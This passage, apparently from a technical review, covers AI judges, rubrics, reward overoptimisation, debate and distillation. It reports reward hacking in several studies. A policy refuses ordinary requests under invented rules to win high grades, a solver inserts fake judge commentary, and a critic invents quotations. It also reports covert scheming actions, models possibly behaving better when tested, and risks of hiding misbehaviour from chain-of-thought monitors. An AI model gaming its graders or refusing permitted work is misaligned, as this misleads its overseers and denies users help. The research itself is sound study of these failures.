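A pointwise judge grades each answer separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. GRPO needs a reward for every answer in a group. For eight answers, a pointwise judge gives eight grades, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For sixteen answers, these numbers rise to 16, 120 and 240. Pairwise results must also be converted into rewards, for example by counting each answer's wins. Liu, Yu and colleagues mainly used pointwise judges because pairwise comparison takes so many more judgements.

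Comparing answers side by side can make small differences easier to see, but in *Direct Advantage Regression*, models agreed with people more often when they scored answers separately. A judge can also grade several answers in one prompt, as DeepSeek's generalist reward model does. This allows comparison without a separate call for every pair.

### Judges that write a critique first

A judge that writes an assessment and ends with a grade is often called a generative reward model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek trained from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes principles suited to that question, criticises each answer against those principles, and grades it from 1 to 10.

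A preliminary experiment tested whether such principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Gemma improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct grades, accuracy rose to 77.8% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for Gemma. Because this filtering relied on knowing the correct answers, these figures probably overstate what good principles would achieve on new questions. Still, the result gave the researchers a reason to train the judge to write better principles.

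In the first stage of training, the judge wrote several critiques of each set of answers. The researchers discarded critiques that gave the highest grade to the wrong answer, dropped questions on which every critique was right, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. For some questions they told the judge which answer was best, but it then sometimes took shortcuts to that verdict in its critiques. In the second stage, they trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when it graded the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. When the judge graded a single answer, its grade had to match the known one. Because preference labels make verdicts checkable, the method that trains a policy on mathematics can also train a judge.

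Developers can also use more computation for each judgement. DeepSeek-GRM writes 32 critiques of the same answers, each with its own principles, and adds up the grades. An answer's total lies between 32 and 320, which allows finer distinctions than a single grade. Repetition doesn't help a standard reward model, because it returns the same number every time. The researchers also trained a second reward model to assess the critiques and keep the better half.

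| Model | Average accuracy on four test sets | Accuracy on answers with checkable correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, also built on Gemma-2-27B | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 critiques | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 57.6% |

The standard reward model was still the most accurate on checkable tasks, even against the filtered critiques. It also led on one test set of preferences, with 68.3% against 67.2% for the filtered critiques, but fell behind on the other two sets. On RMB, the broad test set among these two, it scored 57.9%, compared with 69.0% for a single DeepSeek-GRM critique. Writing a critique seems to have made the judge's accuracy more even across kinds of question, without improving it on all of them. The paper leaves training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM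 to future work.

### Judges trained to reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used reasoning judges to train policies. Their gold evaluator, whose grades they treated as correct, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It graded about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these grades to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

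The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its grades. They then went through GRPO with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's grade and *s* is the gold evaluator's. A grade one point off earns 0.99, one three points off earns 0.89, and an invalid grade earns −1. The second stage mainly fixed the form of the output. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judge's outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

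Judges trained with GRPO alone, without first imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning, were less effective for training policies. Much of a reasoning judge's value in this experiment therefore came from distilling the larger gold evaluator into the smaller judge.

After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers. But when the judges were used to train policies, gpt-oss-120b gave far higher grades to those trained with reasoning judges, partly because of reward hacking. As with the reward models of Lee and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of performance in training.

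### Rubrics

A single grade out of ten doesn't show why an answer scored well. A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They had GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

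$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training used fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The usual reward for a correct result in mathematics is a rubric with a single criterion.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but a doctor should start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk but shows no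 calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | No |
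| Avoids the pitfall of omitting the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The two rewards are almost the same, although answer A recommends five times the dose in the reference answer. A weighted sum lets points earned elsewhere offset a dangerous error. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric, with each criterion marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give one overall grade from 1 to 10. This judge can mark an answer down heavily for a single serious mistake. This version did best overall, though its grade is harder to trace to particular criteria.

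The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 answers per question. Compared with a judge that graded answers without a rubric, the best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains. A further experiment trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

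| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with an AI rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge with an AI rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, showing the judge a reference answer closed most of the gap. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than this, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Having a model turn the reference answer into a rubric produced a clearer gain of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning did worst here, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that it could match AI feedback. One possible reason is that a few thousand expert answers are too few for a model to learn to imitate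 them well.

The number of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a separate test, rubrics with only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9%, and full rubrics gave 37.2%. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

Rubrics may also make smaller judges more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.8 with the 32-billion-parameter one, so the benefit does not shrink steadily as judges grow. A rubric also cannot always replace reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, the resulting policies still scored poorly when gpt-oss-120b graded them.

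Rubrics can help even when a program can check the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that uses them to penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that using program-checked rewards for some problems and rubric rewards for open-ended questions together worked better than using either alone.

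### Judges with a written policy

A developer can also give the judge a document that applies to many prompts. The labelling model in *Constitutional AI* read one principle at a time from such a document. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the model being trained learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite deliberative alignment as a successful example of reasoning models serving as judges for safety training. OpenAI reports that its o3 and o4-mini models can reason about the company's safety policies when a prompt may be unsafe.

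In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers used deliberative alignment with written rules against scheming, or pretending to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. The figures measure the effect of the whole training procedure, so they don't show how much the judge contributed.

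### What the judge sees

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge can read this reasoning or only the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. If a judge penalises such reasoning, the policy may learn to leave it out without changing its behaviour. People and monitoring systems would then lose a way to detect the misbehaviour.

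OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has not always succeeded. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI uses language models as graders, which read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. In some training of recent models, these graders also saw the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

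Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. How much such exposure matters depends on whether the reasoning affects the scores.

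### Length and self-preference

Longer answers often get better grades even when they are no better. To estimate how much this contributed to their results, Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts an evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to predict the choice for answers of equal length. This correction lowered direct RLAIF's win rate on summaries from 74% to 65% against the baseline, and from 60% to 56% against the policy trained with a reward model. The correction applies to the human evaluation, not to the judge's grades, so the policy can still learn to write longer summaries. The researchers suggest adding a training loss that encourages all policies to write summaries of similar length.

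Rubrics do not remove the problem and may make it worse. All seven criteria in the bicarbonate example reward the answer for including something, so a longer answer has more chances to score. The instructions for writing rubrics suggest making conciseness an optional criterion when brevity is valued. That criterion would have a weight of 0.3, less than half the weight of an important one.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. It can distort both training and evaluation. In the helpfulness experiment of Lee and colleagues, the judge and the initial policy were the same model, but people made the final comparison, so self-preference could not directly inflate the 66% win rate. Liu, Yu and colleagues were training Qwen3 models as judges, so they avoided using a Qwen3 model as their gold evaluator.

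Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge during training and as the evaluator on HealthBench. This overlap alone cannot explain the advantage of rubrics, because the policy trained without them had the same judge. But HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so the rubric-trained policy had been optimized for a similar kind of scoring. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of a general improvement, because its questions have fixed correct answers.

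## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model or judge

Every reward model and judge makes mistakes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the scores are correct. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher measured reward goes with a lower true reward. In some experiments the policy improves and then gets worse, while in others it hardly improves because the judge already accepts many wrong answers when training begins and the policy learns to write more of them. Stopping early can help in the first case but not in the second.

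### How quality rises and then falls

To detect the fall, researchers need a better measure of quality than the reward, but human ratings of every checkpoint would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold evaluator's score.

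They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the average gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

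The initial policy has a score of 0. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, α − β log *d* − β, is zero when log *d* = 1. The gold score therefore peaks at *d* = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4, where it is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.36. It falls to 0.98 at *d* = 5 and to zero at *d* = 7.39, a divergence of 55. The reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell that the gold score is falling.

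Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-*n* does for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimisation two methods have applied.

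Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, one point better in true quality, and the other point is noise. The reward overstates the improvement, but quality still rises.

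Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The researchers tested only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

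DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in the gold score more strongly than they support the logarithm in the formula. Correcting for length during training did not remove the fall and may have made it worse.

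### Answers that mislead the gold evaluator too

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with the Qwen3 judges they had trained on gpt-oss-120b's grades, keeping gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (0 is chance, 100 is perfect agreement) and the grades gpt-oss-120b gave the policies trained against each judge.

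| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained with GRPO only | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained first on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained first on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, yet its policies ended up with low grades.

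The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B and were trained for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the top grade of 9 from their judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges let the gpt-oss-120b grades peak higher and delayed the collapse, but none prevented it.

When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. The researchers read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy to find out why. The policy was refusing ordinary requests, citing invented rules against them, and adding remarks that praised the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high grades even though its instructions were to mark down text written to earn a high score. Several further changes to the instructions did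 not help.

The same trick worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 did, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, won 86.2% on the technical prompts and 90.8% in creative writing. The two Qwen policies did not reach this level.

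The high gold scores, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that reasoning judges solve the problem. A likely explanation is that a judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also learns its errors, so both models overrate the same answers. The results for judges trained with GRPO alone fit this explanation, because policies trained against them learned to produce answers that the judge overrated but gpt-oss-120b did not.

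### Errors the judge makes from the start

On mathematics problems, the known answer can replace the gold evaluator, so persuasive writing cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right.

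There were 12 policy-judge pairs, involving eight judges. The table shows the six pairs with Qwen2.5 judges, tested on 200 problems that were not used to train the policies.

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted, start to step 150 | Correct answers, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
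| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

No pair gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any checkpoint, averaged over repeated runs. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the result.

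Wang also ran the same training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judge's reward had held it back. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which could be chance, so the short training or the small model may explain its lack of progress better than the judge does.

The accuracy of the answers sampled during training overstated how much the policy had improved. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's sampled answers became 13 percentage points more accurate in 50 steps, but its most probable answers improved by only 0.4 points. Training had mostly made the policy sample its most probable answers more often. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar effect.

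### Judge quality and the capability gap

Wang tested two explanations for how soon a policy fools a judge. The first is that it depends on the capability gap between them, so that a policy fools a judge sooner when the judge is only slightly more capable than the policy, or less capable. The second, simpler explanation is that it depends on the judge's quality alone. He measured quality by how often a judge scores a correct solution above a wrong one, and the gap by comparing that figure with the policy's accuracy.

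Better judges lost less of their initial resistance to wrong answers. Across the 12 pairs, this loss had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality and −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy, though the second correlation could be due to chance. A comparison that Wang specified in advance also counts against the gap as the main explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger policy, but the policy trained against the smaller judge fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

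These results make it hard to believe that the gap alone determines the pace, at least for judges that are ahead of the policy. They do not establish that judge quality determines it instead, because 12 pairs with two to four runs each are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against 61%), so the experiment provides little evidence about policies far more capable than their judges. All the judges answered in one word, without reasoning first. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and drafted the text, and that he checked the results.

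A judge's size is a useful guide to its quality only within a family of models. In the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the larger judge was harder to fool. But among judges of similar size, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen model lost 37% of its initial resistance, the Llama model 67% and the OLMo model 85%.

### Penalties, fresh labels and several judges

The KL penalty has protected poorly against reward hacking in these tests. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and every policy still hacked it. Gao and colleagues caution that their result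 may depend on other training settings. Even so, developers can only use a penalty to keep the policy near its best point if they know where that point is, and finding it requires the true measure of quality that the reward model was meant to replace.

Periodically retraining the reward model on fresh labels addresses the cause more directly, because the answers it scores are then closer to those it learned from. Gao and colleagues derive from their curve that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds adds

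$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final gold score. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, two rounds would raise the score at *d* = 2.72 from 1.36 to 2.30. This is a prediction, not a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. The labeller also has to judge the new answers correctly. Fresh labels from gpt-oss-120b would have endorsed the Llama policy's refusals.

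Another common way to limit overoptimisation is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models or judges (*RubricArmor*, 2026). An ensemble can cancel only the errors that its members do not share. The refusals fooled a Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so an average of the three would still have rewarded them. In Wang's tests, however, a Llama judge rejected nearly all the wrong solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, but accepted some of those that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges. An ensemble of judges from different model families might therefore help against ordinary mistakes, though Wang did not train a policy with one.

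### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A developer can test a judge for known weaknesses before training, but a weakness does no harm if the policy never produces answers that exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose a measure called exposure, which is how often the policy writes a certain kind of answer multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose each training step has 256 answers. A trick that appears in 1% of them and works 80% of the time earns an average of 2.0 rewards per step. One that appears in 3% and works 40% of the time earns 3.1, so the policy should learn it first even though the judge rejects a larger share of those answers.

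The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a claim to be correct with no mathematics behind it, on judges that could see the correct answer. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs with seven judges, and in 12 of those runs the policy learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but could be identified from the judge's error rate alone in only 6.

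Overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of exploitation. Of two closely related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. Exploitation happened only on hard problems. On a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only answer in its GRPO group to earn a reward, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

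Blocking a known weakness delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the trick the policy had used before. The policy began exploiting a different trick 10 steps later than in the original run in one case, and 20 steps later in the other.

The policy wrote these empty answers by itself in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Exposure therefore predicts which of several listed tricks a policy will find, once the policy sometimes writes them. It would not have predicted the Llama policy's refusals unless someone had already listed them, and Wang's fluent solutions with a wrong sum hardly count as a trick.

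### Rubrics that leave something out

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy trained on medical rubrics with the model it started from. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy had learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric did not mention. Judges without a rubric have biases too, but those biases alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

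*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy does not train against a fixed rubric. To detect hacking, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, and the procedure counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This check finds the training judge's errors, but it would miss the failure in the medical experiment, where the strong judges agreed that the answers met the criteria. Dropping criteria also cannot supply missing ones. *RubricArmor* instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

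Developers also need to know when reward hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build known biases into a judge so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them. They then test whether an AI agent can identify that moment from the training logs.

### Debate

In debate, a second player looks for mistakes in the answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy played both solver and critic, writing a solution and then, with a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.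 If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

Without the critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert text disguised as the judge's commentary, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the judge continued to distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

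| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the difference between using the judge alone and using a reward for correct answers. The gain at peak performance is only about two percentage points. The steadier performance after the peak matters more, because a developer without correct answers to check against cannot tell when to stop training.

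The benefit depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. But the limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction like this, debate training by default produces a critic that hacks the judge. They also describe concurrent work by another group in which the critic won with spurious objections and hacking grew worse.

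When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy hacked it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. But the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

Two changes that need less compute than debate did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led the solver to hack the judge sooner, and making the solver number its steps lowered its peak accuracy. Debate takes more training steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because only about half of each batch trains the solver. This form of debate has not been tested on questions without a definite answer, where the judge would find it harder to reject a persuasive but wrong critique.

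## Why it matters whose text the student is trained on

A judge only grades answers, while a teacher supplies texts or token probabilities for the student to learn from. The developer must decide whether to train the student on its own text or on text that the teacher or another author wrote.

### Early forms of distillation

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. An image classifier that recognises a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to wrong answers, and "garbage truck" gets many times more than "carrot". These probabilities show which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

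These probabilities are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the network's scores *z* by a temperature *T* before converting them to probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −2. At a temperature of 1, garbage truck gets a probability of 0.0009 and carrot 0.000006. At a temperature of 5, they get 0.18 and 0.07. The student trains at the higher temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards.

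On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected its tendency to predict "3" too rarely. They tuned that correction on the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the small network had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

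Each token a language model generates becomes part of the prefix for the next one, whereas a digit classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compares two ways of distilling a translation model. In word-level distillation, the student learns the teacher's probabilities at each word of a human translation. In sequence-level distillation, the aim is to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. There are too many possible sentences to compute that loss directly, so the teacher translates each training sentence once, and the student is trained on those translations by supervised fine-tuning.

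A single translation is a crude approximation of the teacher's whole distribution, holding on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and 2.3% for Thai. Training on that one translation nevertheless worked better than word-level distillation from English to German and about as well from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. In both methods, however, the student trains on prefixes it did not generate.

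### How small errors can grow

A student trained this way never practises continuing from its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias.

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller on a person's steering in a kart-racing game. More laps of data did not stop the kart from falling off the track, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the controller never learned what to do when Mario stood right against one, and often got stuck there.

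Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert reaches, the learner departs from the expert's action with probability *e*. The learner's actions determine what it meets next, so one mistake can take it into a situation that its training data never covered. In the worst case it then pays the full cost at every remaining step. A first mistake can come at any of *T* steps, with a probability of at most *e* each time, and costs at most *T*:

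$$\text{extra cost} \le T \times e \times T = eT^2$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the limit is 100. A task of 100 steps cannot cost more than that, so the bound does not rule out complete failure. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example in which a sequence predictor makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average. With the same numbers that is about 29, although the predictor would make only one mistake if every earlier output were correct. This happens, for example, when each output of 0 or 1 depends on the one before, so that a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it.

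The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation that the learner reached, and the algorithm adds these examples to the data and retrains. Suppose the learner ends up with an error rate of *e* in the situations it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

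$$\text{extra cost} \le u\,e\,T$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, this limit equals *u*. If the expert can repair any mistake with an added loss of 3, the limit is 3. If a mistake cannot be repaired, *u* can be as high as 100, and the advantage over copying the expert's own runs disappears. The comparison also assumes the same *e* in both cases, but an error rate of 1% may be harder to reach in the learner's situations than in the expert's. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training, with one lap per round.

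### Whether the argument holds for language models

For a language model, the situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and *T* can be in the thousands. Counting mistakes is harder than in a racing game, because several tokens are often equally good. If a teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.49 each, two copies of that teacher will pick different tokens about half the time without either being wrong. The error rate *e* should therefore count only tokens that harm the answer.

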